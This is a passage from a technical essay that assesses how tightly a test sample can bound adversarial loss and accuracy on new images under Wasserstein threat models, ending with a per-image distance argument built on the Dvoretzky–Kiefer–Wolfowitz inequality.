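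Even a very large K inside the exponential could not fix them, because the inequality has to hold for every possible source, including one whose images are spread evenly over all pixel values. Almost every new image from that source would differ from each of the 10,000 sample images by more than 0.4 in at least one pixel value.

Natural images vary far less than that, so they may effectively occupy fewer dimensions. The number of dimensions would have to be very small to help. The following figures ignore K.

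| Dimensions | N^(−1/n) with 10,000 images | Images needed to reach 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 | 33 million |
| 10 | 0.40 | 10^15 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 10^45 |
| 3,072 | 0.997 | 10^4,619 |

A small Wasserstein distance requires nearly every new image to have a close counterpart in the sample. At 8/255 in the l∞ norm, a counterpart would have to be a near-duplicate, and two different photographs are much further apart. Bai and colleagues present the corollaries as theory and list an empirical check as future work.

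Chu's 2026 paper on concave certificates has the same problem. Its Corollary 4 limits how far the average loss on new images can exceed the average on the sample, for every network in a family, if the source lies within ε of the sample. Unlike standard limits, this one need not grow with the network's depth and width. For a language model the size of GPT-3 and a billion samples, Chu calculates that a standard limit contains a term of about 365, which makes it uninformative. But Chu acknowledges that ε must still be of the order of N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of dimensions. With the 12,288 dimensions in this example, that is 0.998.

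### Guarantees that avoid the image dimension

A small Wasserstein distance guarantees far more than an evaluator needs. It makes the sample average close to the true average for every function with a moderate Lipschitz constant, whereas the evaluator cares about the loss of one network. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that for one fixed loss, the error is of the order of 1/√N. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−t),

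true average loss ≤ sample average + L × √(τt/N).

The constant τ depends on the source. Gao assumes that any distribution with relative entropy H to the source lies within a Wasserstein distance of √(τH) from it. For p = 1, this holds for every source with bounded images when τ is twice the square of the largest possible distance between two images.

That distance can make the margin depend on the dimension again. In the l∞ norm the largest distance is 1, and with 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the square root in the formula is 0.024. In the l2 norm the largest distance is √3,072, or about 55, and the square root is 1.36. If an l2 attack of size 1/2 raises the average cross-entropy by 0.15, L is at least 0.3, so the margin is at least 0.41, which is more than the clean loss of 0.40 in the earlier example.

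Gao also covers all the networks that a developer might choose in training, which requires a larger margin. In a basic version of the argument, the margin grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to N. This square root is about 27 for a WideResNet-28-10 with roughly 36 million parameters and 50,000 training images. A more refined argument removes this dependence for some kinds of model.

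Gao's result bounds the clean loss on new images, not the adversarial loss or accuracy. The theorems use a Wasserstein budget that is meant to prevent overfitting and shrinks like 1/√N as the sample size N grows. An attacker's budget, by contrast, stays the same however many images the developer collects.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, keep the budget fixed. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and some β, that it has the same Lipschitz constant for every network in the family, and that finitely many networks can approximate the family to any given precision. They compare the family's lowest achievable adversarial loss on the sample with its lowest on the source. The probability that one exceeds the other by 2D + ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²N/β²), where D measures the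 size of the family and, under suitable conditions, shrinks like 1/√N. They also prove that a network trained to minimise the adversarial loss on the sample has close to the lowest possible adversarial loss on the source.

For a single network under the pointwise threat, the theorem's D is zero because the adversarial loss is an average of separate maxima, one per image. With β = 1 and 10,000 images, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.012, which is ordinary sampling error. For the same network under the W2 threat, the constants in D make the margin at least 0.2 on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. The margin would be far larger for a family of networks with millions of parameters. The theorem therefore shows that the sample value converges to the true one, but it gives no useful number for 10,000 images.

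The theorem also doesn't apply directly to accuracy, because the error count changes in jumps and so has no Lipschitz constant. An evaluator can instead bound the share of errors from above by capping cross-entropy at log 2 and dividing by log 2, as before. For one network under the pointwise threat, sampling then adds 1.2 percentage points to that bound. The evaluator still needs a proven upper bound on the sample's adversarial loss.

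### One distance per image

For a single network, a much better guarantee holds under the W2 threat, and it applies to accuracy itself. It follows from a formula that Birrell and Shen start from, although they don't draw this conclusion. Like the earlier ceiling on the loss, the formula penalizes squared distance with a weight γ, but with the best γ it gives the adversarial loss exactly.

Let the loss count errors, and let r be the distance from an image to its nearest error, with r = 0 if the network is already wrong. At price γ, the attacker gains 1 − γr² by causing the error, or nothing if that is negative. The formula becomes

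1 − Aδ = min over γ ≥ 0 of [γδ² + average of max(0, 1 − γr²)].

For the two images at distances of 0.5 and 0.7 with a budget of 0.5, the best multiplier is 1/0.49. The expression then equals 0.51 + 0.245, or about 0.76, so accuracy is 24%, as in the earlier calculation.

This formula uses only r from each image, which is a single number instead of 3,072. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about samples of single numbers, therefore applies. With 95% confidence, the share of 10,000 test images with r below a threshold is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share, for all thresholds at once. Since max(0, 1 − γr²) never increases with r and stays between 0 and 1, its average is also within 1.4 points of the true value for every γ. Adversarial accuracy on the test set is therefore within 1.4 points of adversarial accuracy on the source.

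This argument needs independent test images and a network that doesn't depend on them. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or separation between classes. Nobody knows the exact distances, but the same margin applies if we replace them with proven safe distances, which give a lower bound, or with distances that an attacker finds for each image separately, which give an upper bound. The search by Le and colleagues finds distances of the second kind, so their upper bound of 25.19% on the test set for the ResNet-18 under the W2 threat implies an adversarial accuracy of at most about 26.6% on new images from the same source.
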